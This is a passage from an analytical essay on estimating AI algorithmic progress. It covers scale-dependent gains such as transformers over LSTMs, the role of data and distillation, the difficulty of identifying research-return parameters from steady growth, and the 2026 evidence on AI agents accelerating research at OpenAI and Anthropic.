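| 2 | 10²¹ | 65 | 3.2 × 10²¹ | 3.2 |
| 4 | 10²² | 80 | 10²³ | 10 |
| 6 | 10²³ | 95 | 3.2 × 10²⁴ | 32 |

Measured efficiency rises 1.8-fold a year, as smoothly as it would if researchers were making discoveries at a steady rate. If the company stopped enlarging its training runs in year 4, the measured gain would stay at 10-fold.

The result also depends on the baseline. If its models are compared with the new design instead of the old one, the company makes no progress in any year. The MIT researchers give a real example using a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers, all built to the same design. The efficiency of these models grows by about 63 per cent a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at twice that of transformers without experts.

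### An extrapolation over five orders of magnitude

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* extrapolates its curves to the largest training runs of 2023 and estimates a total gain of 6,930-fold since 2012, or 2.2-fold a year, mostly from the two scale-dependent inventions. This explains most of the 22,000-fold gain estimated by Ho and colleagues, but the LSTM experiments stop below 10¹⁷ FLOP. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho objects to extrapolating five orders of magnitude beyond the data, because the degree of scale dependence might change with scale.

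A later version of the study lowers the total gain to 3,360-fold, but this estimate is uncertain. Making the difference between the two exponents 25 per cent larger or smaller, while holding the losses measured at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, gives a range from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The two scale-dependent inventions still account for most of the gain across this range.

The LSTM curve is also the less reliable of the two, because few researchers have studied how to scale LSTMs. The MIT researchers found that switching off dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training, cut the loss of one LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. On their scaling curve, that improvement is equivalent to using about eight times the compute, which is more than the transformer's advantage at 10¹⁵ FLOP. If other settings matter as much, the curve for a well-tuned LSTM could have a different slope. If the transformer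 had never existed, researchers would presumably have spent the years since 2017 improving LSTMs or inventing something else, so a 2012-style LSTM is a poor substitute for what they would be using now.

Some errors run in the opposite direction. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that the study treats mixture of experts as a constant twofold gain, whereas two later papers found that the gain grows with compute. Their estimates of its size differ widely, with one reporting a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP and the other a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP.

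The experiments provide strong, direct evidence that the transformer's curve is steeper than the LSTM's, but any estimate of how much this contributed at the scale of real products is close to a guess.

### A lower r when compute stops growing

A software intelligence explosion happens, by definition, on fixed hardware, so the relevant rate is how fast efficiency grows when training compute is held constant. If the gain from an invention rises with training compute C as C^κ, the measured rate is too high by κ times the growth rate of compute. If κ is 0.39 and compute grows 4.2-fold a year (1.44 log points), the excess is 0.56 log points a year. That is about half of the threefold yearly gain (1.10 log points) estimated by Ho and colleagues. Ho and Whitfill's estimate of r from company inputs uses that threefold gain, and removing the excess would lower it from 0.96 to 0.47.

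Forethought makes a similar correction using an early version of the MIT results. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency rose 21,400-fold along the historical path of growing compute, doubling every 7 months, but only 155-fold with compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, doubling every 13 months. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain comes from replacing LSTMs with transformers, so later inventions contributed very little at that scale. Tadepalli's low estimate of efficiency growth, which leaves out scale-dependent inventions, would by itself give an r of only 0.1.

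### Davidson's argument about how often companies measure

Davidson accepts that this bias exists but thinks it is small in AI companies' own figures. Suppose an invention gives a 1.1-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP and a 4-fold gain at 10²⁵. If the gain rises steadily between those points, it is about 1.8-fold at 10²². A company that found the invention when its runs used 10²² FLOP, but measured the gain after they reached 10²⁵, would record a 4-fold gain. More than half of that, in logarithms, would come from the larger runs. A company that measured progress every few months would compare each model with recent methods that already included the invention, and its compute would have had little time to grow between measurements.

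We can use Davidson's invented numbers to test how small the bias is. As before, a company trains a new model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and last year's methods would have needed 10²⁶ to match it, a gain of 3.3. To remove the effect of the larger run, the company would use the new methods to train a model with only 10²⁵ FLOP, the amount its previous model took. If last year's methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match this smaller model, the gain with compute held fixed is 2.5.

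In log points, the two gains are 1.20 and 0.92, so the uncorrected rate is 31 per cent too high. Correcting the bias from measuring once a year would lower an r of 1.2 to 0.92. On these numbers, the bias is large enough to move estimates this close to 1 across the threshold.

Measuring more often reduces the bias. The bias is the growth in compute since the last measurement multiplied by how much steeper the new methods have made the curve. If both change evenly over the year, each change is a quarter as large after three months, so each quarterly measurement has a sixteenth of the yearly bias, and four of them add up to a quarter. The overstatement then falls from 31 per cent to about 7 per cent, and an r of 1.2 becomes 1.12.

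Davidson is guessing how often companies measure, and most published estimates of r don't use company measurements. Those that rely on Ho and colleagues' threefold gain use data from 2012 onward, which include the change from LSTMs to transformers, so they probably need a much larger correction. Efficiency estimates from models released since 2023 mostly compare transformers with other transformers, so they avoid the largest known bias but not smaller ones, such as the growing advantage of mixture of experts.

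Frequent measurement also can't correct for any effect of compute on discovery. Forethought argues that scale-dependent inventions become easier to notice as runs get larger, because even a clumsy version clearly beats the old method. If compute stopped growing, researchers might run out of inventions that work at the scale they had reached. But each increase in scale may make a new set of inventions available, and a company that had just expanded quickly would have explored little of the latest set. If its compute then stopped growing, it could make faster progress than we would predict from past data. Nobody has measured either effect.

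Josephson cites DeepSeek as an example of progress without record amounts of compute. The Chinese company trained its V3 model in 2.8 million GPU-hours, while Meta used 30.8 million on more powerful chips for the largest Llama 3.1 model. Many of DeepSeek's savings came from methods that work best in large models. A company can evidently use such methods with far less compute than its richest rivals, although its training runs still have to be large by the standards of a few years earlier.

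### The case for better data

Ho doubts that changes in algorithms are big enough to explain the measured gains. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, and tenfold progress a year would make the newer model's methods about a million times as efficient. Yet both are transformers, and the differences between them seem too small to produce a gain that large.

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that most of the gain came from data. As Epoch AI summarises the case, developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily processed and often AI-generated text, chosen to teach the tasks they care about. They also spend heavily on data, and one supplier, Surge AI, had more than $1 billion in revenue. This spending suggests that companies value data highly, but we can't infer from it how much compute the data save.

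Patel and Han ran the most direct test. They credited data with a 12-fold gain between 2019 and 2025 and model recipes with a 3.7-fold gain. By these figures, data contributed about two thirds of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. Loss is not comparable between models trained on different data, so they used the average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Their largest training runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP.

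When Patel and Han changed the recipe and data together, efficiency rose by 57 per cent a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. Multiplying the two separate gains would give 44-fold, so adding up separate measurements overstates the progress, as it does with the transformer components. In log points, the combined rate is less than half the rate that Ho and colleagues estimated. Patel and Han attribute this partly to the small scale of their runs and partly to what they left out, including synthetic data and text that companies commission from experts.

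The share due to data could be quite different in frontier models. Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering helps small models most, because they have little capacity to spare for poor text. Forethought cites a data-filtering paper that found the benefit shrinks as compute grows, until it is best not to filter at all. Many recipe improvements also keep large runs from failing, a benefit that an experiment on small models does not measure. Both effects would reduce data's share at larger scales, while including synthetic data would probably raise it.

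### Synthetic data and distillation

Synthetic data can move compute out of the training run instead of saving it. Suppose a company spends 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP generating text, then trains a model on it with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and reaching the same performance with the old data would have taken 10²⁶ FLOP. Efficiency has risen 3.3-fold by the usual definition, which counts only the training run, but has only doubled if the compute used to generate the text is included. If the company can reuse the text for many models, its real saving per model is closer to 3.3-fold.

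*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes distillation as the main reason why running a model of given ability has become cheaper. Distillation explains less of the progress at the frontier, where there is no stronger model to learn from. Ho also notes that some estimates of training efficiency try to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still find very fast progress, so he isn't convinced that these two factors explain it.

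*I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a comment in reply to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress*, gives an example of a large compute saving without either technique. DeepMind's 2021 Gopher models needed only about a tenth of the compute that two open model families from 2023 used to reach the same scores on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning. The commenter found no algorithm in the Gopher paper that obviously explained the difference. Ordinary data selection might explain it. Gopher was trained on DeepMind's own collection, while both 2023 families were trained on the Pile, a public collection that did worse than the 2019 web text in Patel and Han's experiment.

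If better data did produce much of the gain, the estimates of r may also be too high, because the usual measures of research effort leave out payments to data suppliers. OpenAI and Anthropic now spend billions of dollars on data, and if that spending has grown faster than staff and compute, r is lower than estimated. The gains from data may also run out, because most of the datasets that Patel and Han tested are selections from the same crawl of the web, and companies can only improve a fixed stock of text so far. However, Ryan Greenblatt, whom they quote, observed that much past progress on data looks like something automated researchers could achieve by trial and error, training models on different selections and comparing the results.

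### Anthropic's models below 10²⁶ FLOP

Evidence from 2026 makes it harder to attribute recent progress to larger training runs. In December, Anthropic disclosed that most of its models that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Kaplan wrote that these included some that advanced the frontier. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese press report on the disclosure, Kaplan also wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated capability growth in recent years. Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any single run exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP.

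Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives a rough starting point. In March 2025, Willison (2025) quoted a writer whom Anthropic had told that it was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model either. Suppose, for illustration, that training it took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A 2026 model below 10²⁶ FLOP would then have used at most 3.3 times as much compute. Even if an invention's advantage grew with compute as steeply as the transformer's did over the LSTM, 3.3 times the compute would raise that advantage only 1.6-fold. Any larger gain in efficiency would have to come from new methods or data.

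However, the disclosure gives only an upper limit for "most" models, which is much less informative than a figure for each, and the exceptions may be the most capable ones. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thinks the disclosure is consistent with Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models having used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. He also suggests that Claude Opus 4.8 may have learned partly from Mythos 5 by distillation. If so, some of the progress in the smaller models depended on a larger training run that their own compute totals don't include. Anthropic also has an interest in what the disclosure shows, because it is campaigning for a lower regulatory threshold.

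The disclosure doesn't separate algorithms from data, or pretraining from later stages. 机器之心 reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical pretraining losses. Their scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index still rose from 130 to 140.5. That improvement must have come mainly from post-training, which neither the MIT study nor Patel and Han's experiment covers. It could reflect better methods, better training tasks or more compute for reinforcement learning. Forethought suspects that reinforcement learning is scale-dependent, because a model has to succeed at a task some of the time before it can learn from its successes. However, it knows of no conclusive evidence for this.

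Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. So even if Anthropic's models improved without much larger training runs, their progress may have depended on a growing supply of chips.

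## Why can steady past growth not tell the models apart?

Data can distinguish two models only where their predictions differ. Research effort and training compute have both grown fairly steadily throughout the deep-learning era, so both are closely correlated with time. Given this steady growth, a model driven by effort, by compute or by the date alone predicts exponential growth in efficiency, and researchers can choose its constants to match the observed rate. The same identification problem arises with Wright's law and Moore's law, which coincide when output grows exponentially, a result known as Sahal's identity.

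### One history and four models that fit it

Suppose that research effort has doubled every year, training compute has quadrupled every year, and efficiency has risen 2.83-fold every year, which is what Ho and colleagues' eight-month halving time comes to. Four models fit that history exactly:

- Calendar time: efficiency rises by 1.04 log points a year regardless of effort.
- Research without duplication: the law of motion with λ = 1 and β = 2/3.
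- Research with duplication: the law of motion with λ = 1/2 and β = 1/3.
- Training scale: efficiency is proportional to training compute to the power 0.75, and 4^0.75 is 2.83.

The two research models agree because r is 1.5 in both, and another ten years of the same growth would not separate them. Forecasters therefore often assume a value for λ. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) assumes a λ of 3/4 for the whole economy, which gives a β of 2.4. With a λ of 1, the same history would give a β of 3.2. Both values of λ fit past growth equally well, but the choice affects the paper's forecast of what happens when AI makes the number of effective researchers grow much faster.

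Even r is hard to estimate precisely without assuming that more research effort speeds up progress. Erdil and colleagues refitted their model of US productivity to 100 resampled versions of the data. Six gave a negative λ, which would mean that more research slows progress. The standard error of r was 17.4 across all the samples, but only 0.056 across those with a positive λ.

### Freezing effort or multiplying it by ten

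The predictions diverge once effort leaves its trend. Suppose effort changes overnight to m times its current level and then stays flat. Just before the change, efficiency grows at the rate g = θ·A(0)^(−β)·E^λ. The change multiplies E^λ by m^λ, and putting this into the integrated law of motion gives

A(t)/A(0) = (1 + β·g·m^λ·t)^(1/β)

where t is the number of years since the change and g is 1.04. In a freeze, m is 1. Without duplication, the gain over the next year is then (1 + 0.69)^1.5, or 2.20-fold. After a tenfold jump it is (1 + 6.9)^1.5, or about 22-fold.

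In the table, training runs keep quadrupling except in the last column, where they stop growing while effort keeps doubling.

| Model | Freeze, after 1 year | Freeze, after 4 years | Tenfold jump, after 1 year | Tenfold jump, after 4 years | Training runs stop growing, after 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | 2.83 | 64 | 2.83 | 64 | 2.83 |
| Research, λ = 1, β = 2/3 | 2.20 | 7.3 | 22 | 154 | 2.83 |
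| Research, λ = 1/2, β = 1/3 | 2.44 | 14 | 9.2 | 156 | 2.83 |
| Training scale | 2.83 | 64 | 2.83 | 64 | 1 |

If research effort is frozen, the predictions of the two research models diverge slowly. They differ by 11 per cent after a year, which is far too little to detect with current measurements, and by a factor of nearly two after four years. If effort jumps, the predictions diverge at once. Efficiency rises faster at first in the model without duplication, but difficulty rises with it, so efficiency in the model with duplication catches up after about four years and is higher from then on. Someone who measured efficiency only once, four years after the jump, could tell that effort matters but would learn nothing about duplication.

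Small departures from the trend do little to distinguish the models. If effort grew by half in one year instead of doubling, the gain would be 2.83-fold under calendar time, 2.65-fold with duplication and 2.53-fold without. The effect of a temporary disturbance also fades once effort is back to doubling every year. About half of any small deviation in the growth rate of efficiency then disappears within a year if λ is 1, or within two years if λ is 1/2. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that this half-life is a matter of months for AI, because compute has grown so fast. The informative data therefore come from just after a change. Cunningham and colleagues estimate r by dividing growth rates, which they consider reasonable because past progress has been smooth, and leave measurement outside steady growth to future work.

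War production has supplied this kind of variation for other technologies. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) cites a study of military products in the Second World War, which found that accumulated experience and a separate time trend contributed about equally to falling costs. A similar mixture would be hard to detect in AI. Suppose half of the 1.04 log points a year comes from calendar time and half from research without duplication. The gain over one year would then be 2.50-fold after a freeze and 7.9-fold after a tenfold jump, close to the 2.44-fold and 9.2-fold gains under the model with duplication. Distinguishing the mixture from that model would take several more years of data.

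### Which change would expose a training-scale effect?

Testing whether efficiency depends on training scale requires holding the size of training runs fixed while research continues. A company that moved chips from its final training runs to experiments would provide a good test, because the research models predict that its progress would speed up and the training-scale model predicts that it would slow down. A general shortage of chips would be a poor test, because it would cut experiments as well as training runs, and both kinds of model would predict a slowdown.

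*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* raises the possibility that efficiency gains usually modeled as a trend over time are really a trend in compute. But a model based on training scale alone would need an exponent of 0.75, about twice the 0.39 that separates the transformer from the LSTM. If compute quadruples each year, an exponent of 0.39 would give only a 1.7-fold yearly gain. The rest would have to come from other scale-dependent changes or from something else.

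*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* suggests testing for scale dependence in existing models by comparing how much capability has improved at a small fixed compute budget and at a large one. Equal improvements would be evidence against a training-scale effect. The paper leaves this comparison for later because too few suitable models exist at very different scales.

Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which capability is

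C = min(A, T)·T

where T is training compute and A is the quality of the available algorithms. Efficiency as researchers usually measure it, C/T, is then whichever of A and T is smaller. If A is 1,000 and T is 100, measured efficiency is 100. Doubling A would change nothing, whereas doubling T would double measured efficiency. If every researcher stopped work, measured efficiency would keep rising until T reached 1,000, and the freeze would seem to confirm the calendar-time model.

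They also suggest another way to interpret the same evidence. Developers may have found methods that suit large runs because their runs were getting larger. If compute had been fixed, developers would have had a reason to look for methods that make better use of small runs, as academic groups already do to some extent. If this interpretation is right, the 1 in the last column of the table is too low, and we could not work out by how much from records of a period when compute was growing.

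### A forecast that depends on the choice of model

Whitfill and colleagues show how much the choice of model can matter. METR's time horizon for AI tasks and OpenAI's research and training compute had both grown at constant rates. They assume that experiment compute is the only input to algorithmic progress, so halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon. OpenAI's spending projections imply that its compute will grow more slowly from about 2028, so the model predicts month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. The calendar-time model fits the same past growth but implies no such delay in algorithmic progress.

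Whitfill and colleagues tested part of the model. Within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where the algorithms are nearly the same and only the compute differs, a single slope explained 91 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. This supports the assumed link between training compute and the time horizon, but it isn't evidence about where better algorithms come from. The researchers acknowledge that other models with the same link would pass the test equally well.

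### One average growth rate in place of a series

For many fields, researchers have only an average rate of progress. Suppose efficiency rose 64-fold over four years while effort doubled every year. Steady growth of 2.83-fold a year would produce that total, with an 8-fold gain in each two-year half. A model in which λ is 1/2 and β is zero, meaning that improvements never get harder to find, would produce the same total. The growth rate would then double every two years, so efficiency would rise 4-fold in the first half and 16-fold in the second.

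A measurement at the midpoint would distinguish these two cases if its error were well under a factor of two. Estimating the law of motion without assuming either case would require at least one more measurement, even without noise.

### Errors in measured effort

If a measure of effort is always too low by the same percentage, the constant θ absorbs the error and the estimate of λ is unaffected. But random errors make effort look less important than it is. Suppose effort typically strays from its trend by 10 per cent, and measurements of it are typically off by 20 per cent. The errors then have four times the variance of the real movements, so only a fifth of the measured variation around the trend is real. A regression on deviations from the trend would give a λ of about 0.2 when the true value is 1.

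Steady growth makes the problem worse because it leaves little real variation to measure. Erdil and colleagues think that any serious measure of effort should fit better than the assumption that effort has no effect, but they report that often no measure fits significantly better. Random errors may partly explain this, so it is weak evidence for the calendar-time model.

### An unknown starting stock

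A learning curve requires cumulative effort, including whatever came before the record begins. Suppose a company spends 1, 2, 4 and 8 units of effort in four successive years, and efficiency rises 2.83-fold from the end of each year to the end of the next. The exponent b then depends heavily on the starting stock:

| Effort before the record begins | Cumulative effort at the end of each year | Exponent b, from first and last years |
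|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 3, 7, 15 | 1.15 |
| 1 | 2, 4, 8, 16 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 10, 12, 16, 24 | 3.6 |

Only a starting stock of 1 gives a straight line on logarithmic axes. Choosing the stock that makes the line straight would assume the law that the data are supposed to test, and with noisy data several values would look straight enough. The formula for a freeze or a jump avoids this difficulty because the growth rate just before the change already reflects all earlier effort, but it requires an accurate measurement of that rate.

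### Delays between work and result

Suppose research takes a year to reach a finished model, and effort freezes in January. Efficiency still rises 2.83-fold by December because the gains come from the previous year's work. An analyst who checked then would conclude that effort doesn't matter.

We can't infer the length of the delay between effort and gains from steady growth. When effort doubles every year, last year's effort is always half of this year's, and θ absorbs the factor of two. For the same reason, a regression that includes effort from several past years can't determine which year's effort produced the gains. Whitfill and colleagues leave delays out of their model for simplicity, but note that training time alone must cause some delay.

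### When success attracts funding

Suppose efficiency would rise 2.83-fold a year whatever companies spent, and that investors respond to each year's gain by doubling research budgets. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of budgets gives an r of 1.5, the same as in the research models. But λ is zero, so freezing the budgets would not slow efficiency growth.

Companies also choose how much data and compute to use in the light of how good their algorithms are, which is the source of the selection bias that Whitfill found in estimates of efficiency growth. His derivation implies that steady growth magnifies this bias. In a large sample, the ratio of the estimated effect of data to the true effect is

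1 + Cov(ln D, ε)/V

where D is the amount of data, ε is a laboratory's algorithmic advantage and V is the variance of ln D that remains after removing its time trend. With a covariance of 0.1, the estimate is 10 per cent too high if V is 1, but 50 per cent too high if V is 0.2. The more closely data follow the calendar, the smaller V becomes.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* removes some of the bias by comparing each company only with itself. Its regressions include a separate constant for each company, which controls for lasting differences in productivity but not for temporary ones, such as when a company has a lucky year and gets a larger budget the next.

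### What instruments and lags could fix

An instrument, meaning a factor that affects efficiency only by changing effort, would deal with reverse causation. An accident at a chip factory would delay deliveries to good and bad laboratories alike, but laboratories short of chips also train smaller models, so the accident is not a valid instrument if efficiency depends on training scale. Random delays in researchers' work visas would avoid that problem, but we could use them to estimate only the effect of researchers, not that of experiment compute.

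A valid instrument would also remove the bias from random errors in measured effort, as long as those errors were uncorrelated with the instrument. But the estimates would be less precise. If an instrument accounts for 10 per cent of the variation in effort, standard errors become about three times as large. In the Stockfish study, the standard error of λ would rise from 0.08 to 0.25, and the estimate of 0.39 would no longer differ significantly from zero.

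An easier check is whether effort or efficiency rises first. Effort should rise first if research drives progress, and efficiency should rise first if success attracts funding. But managers and investors act on results before outsiders can measure them. A laboratory might get a promising internal result in March, raise money because of it in June and release the model in December. Effort would then rise before measured efficiency, even though the result had caused the funding. Dated internal records would help, because they would show when the laboratory first knew about the improvement.

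Neither remedy extends the range of the data. An instrument that moves effort by 20 per cent can provide an estimate of λ for changes of about that size. Using the same λ for a thousandfold increase assumes that duplication gets no worse as the number of researchers grows, and that experiments can keep up with the added researchers.

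## What can be learned from the recent acceleration at AI companies?

In 2025 and 2026, AI companies handed more and more of their research to AI agents. This may have raised research effort far above its previous trend within about a year. That should help distinguish between the models, because only the research models predict that algorithmic progress would then speed up without faster growth in training runs. The episode is an imperfect natural experiment, because the leading companies all adopted agents at about the same time, leaving none without them for comparison.

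### Agents at OpenAI

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* reported that the company's researchers were contributing code faster, running more experiments and giving agents more complex work. OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

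*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November, agents could finish 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks related to inference. Some researchers were using up to $23,000 worth of agents a day.

Spending on that scale is many times a researcher's pay, but it does not convert directly into effort. If agents fail at most tasks of one kind, people still have to do those tasks, which delays the rest of the project. The dollar figures may also be inflated. dprkay (2026) suspects in *dprkay's Shortform* that OpenAI values agent use at its public prices, which could be ten times the real cost.

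The November report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), treats lines of code, experiments and OpenAI's own version of Epoch AI's capabilities index as outputs. In the law of motion, code and experiments are part of effort, so only the index can show whether the extra effort achieved anything. OpenAI had warned in September that overall progress would probably not keep up with its counts of code and experiments.

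### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The best evidence on the pace of progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

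Scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. Overall, METR judges that the pace has roughly doubled, though it would not be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

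METR guesses that about 80 per cent of the current acceleration is due to AI, and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. If METR is right on both points, the acceleration is evidence against the calendar-time explanation and the simplest version of the training-scale explanation. The acceleration did not require autonomous AI researchers, since AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help.

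Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, which the models describe. The public has only the index, which also depends on training compute and on training aimed at particular tests. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, and METR is unsure how far scores on well-specified tasks reflect broader ability.

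Anthropic's own figures are close to METR's. In a document released in August, the company said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version of the document had a central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. These numbers all come from one company's records, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if outsiders had collected separate data.

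### A jump, a steeper slope or a late start

A rise in research effort should make the index climb faster. An unusually good model could instead raise it once, after which it would climb at the old rate. The public models alone could fit this second pattern, with a single jump at Mythos, Anthropic's largest model family. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the unreleased models rule this out. Adding them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

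The trend could have both jumped and become steeper. When dprkay refitted METR's graph to allow for both, the slope after Mythos was 1.63 times the earlier one. Starting the new slope ten weeks later, to give researchers time to make use of the model, raised this to 1.69. dprkay guesses that the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and has reached twice the old one only recently. The graph has too few models, and their error bars are too wide, to choose between these fits.

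Another possibility is that Anthropic sped up by switching to large-scale reinforcement learning, a year or more after OpenAI did. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise 90 per cent faster in April 2024, around the time that companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. AI agents were too weak then to be the cause. The blogger nostalgebraist (2026), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, points out that this acceleration was OpenAI's, and that Anthropic's models did not start improving faster until late 2025. Each company's progress sped up once, by a factor of about two.

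This is a serious objection to the natural experiment, and METR itself thinks that factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. The adoption of reinforcement learning can't easily explain why OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen faster since early 2026, because OpenAI had adopted it long before. Larger training runs may have caused some of that fall, though.

### How much effort does a doubled pace require?

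Suppose efficiency was growing steadily at a rate g, and its growth rate then rises to m times g and stays there. Comparing the law of motion on the new path and the old one gives the effort needed after t years, relative to what it would have been on trend:

E/E_trend = m^(1/λ) · e^((m − 1)gt/r)

The first factor is the jump needed at the start, and the second makes up for rising difficulty.

The right value of m is probably above 2, because the index reflects training compute as well as efficiency. If both used to triple every year, effective compute grew 9-fold a year. Measured in log points, twice that pace is 81-fold a year. If training compute still triples, efficiency has to grow 27-fold a year, three times its old pace in log points. The table shows the effort needed, as a multiple of the old trend, if efficiency used to triple every year.

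| λ | β | r | Twice the old pace, at the start | Twice, after a year | Three times the old pace, at the start | Three times, after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 27 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 3.5 | 3 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 4 | 12 | 9 | 81 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 | 4 | 6.9 | 9 | 27 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 16 | 48 | 81 | 729 |

Cotra (2026) reasons similarly in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. For capabilities to improve twice as fast, efficiency might have to grow 2.5 to 3 times as fast, a range Cotra widens to 2 to 3 because METR's estimates are uncertain. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, and only labour has risen, then labour must have risen by the square of the efficiency speedup, or 4- to 9-fold. After allowing for ideas getting harder to find, Cotra estimates that the increase in labour today is perhaps tenfold.

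Cotra is imagining researchers who do everything ten times as fast, rather than ten times as many researchers. Anthropic probably couldn't have achieved the same by hiring, because extra people would get in one another's way. A λ estimated from past hiring could therefore be too low for AI that speeds up individual researchers, in which case the bottom row of the table is too pessimistic.

### Twelvefold by self-report

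Anthropic staff informally report that internal models make them about 12 times as productive, which Cotra notes is surprisingly close to tenfold. But such reports are poor evidence. When Anthropic cited a staff survey in an earlier risk report, METR (2026) objected to the survey's sample size and framing, and noted that people have trouble giving calibrated answers to such questions. Faster coding is also easy to mistake for faster research. Thomas Kwa of METR discusses how the rest of a researcher's work limits the gain. If half of the work is not coding and AI does not speed up that half, even instant coding can only double a researcher's output.

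Experiments also have problems. METR (2026) tried to compare software developers working with and without AI, but a growing number refused to take part because they didn't want to work without it. Those who stayed probably benefited least from AI. Some also ran several agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long each task took.

A newer design avoids the refusals by giving every participant AI. In the pilot in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants were randomly assigned one of two Claude models and had eight hours to speed up a fine-tuning script. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This speed-up is relative to the older model, so the gain over using no AI could be much larger. But the task had a clear score, and AI tends to do well on such tasks.

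To see what the twelvefold figure would imply about r, we need to know how labour combines with experiments. Ryan Greenblatt has proposed that

software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

Here the rate of progress is proportional to the combined inputs, so λ is 1. Twelve times the labour raises effort 3.9-fold if compute for experiments stays on its old trend, and 12-fold if it rises above trend by as much as labour. Putting these into the formula for a year of faster progress gives four values of r:

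| Compute for experiments | r if efficiency grew twice as fast | r if it grew three times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| On its old trend | 1.6 | 8.2 |
| Up 12-fold relative to trend | 0.6 | 1.6 |

A single acceleration and productivity figure are thus consistent with any r from 0.6 to 8. Duplicated effort widens the range further. If λ is 0.5, a 3.9-fold rise in effort would have slightly less than doubled the pace, even if improvements had not become harder to find. The table's values also depend on the assumptions that AI caused the whole acceleration and gave no help before October 2025.

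### AI or the chips?

*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) examines whether compute for experiments stayed on trend. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but a company can also buy chips for experiments. If AI makes each researcher more productive, researchers have more ideas to test, and it becomes worth buying more chips to test them.

Suppose AI makes labour ten times as productive. By Greenblatt's equation, progress becomes 3.5 times as fast with the same chips, and an extra chip becomes 3.5 times as valuable. If the price of a chip doesn't depend on how many the company buys, the company does best to use ten times as many for research, which makes progress ten times as fast. On a logarithmic scale, labour then accounts for 55 per cent of the speed-up and compute for 45 per cent. METR attributes 80 per cent of the recent acceleration to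 AI. Dividing that 80 per cent in the same proportions attributes 44 per cent of the acceleration to AI and 36 per cent to compute, with the other 20 per cent due to something else. If compute had a weight of two thirds instead, as company spending suggests, AI's share would be 27 per cent.

The weak point in this argument is the price of chips. A company that wants ten times as many has to outbid others or divert chips from serving its paying customers. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, reports Tadepalli's figure that AI's share returns to 80 per cent if the cost of extra compute rises about 2.5-fold with every doubling. At that price, a tenfold gain in labour would justify only about twice the compute. Tadepalli also considers whether Anthropic was slow to move chips into research, but finds it implausible that a company that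 cares so much about compute would have made less than a third of the best adjustment after a year.

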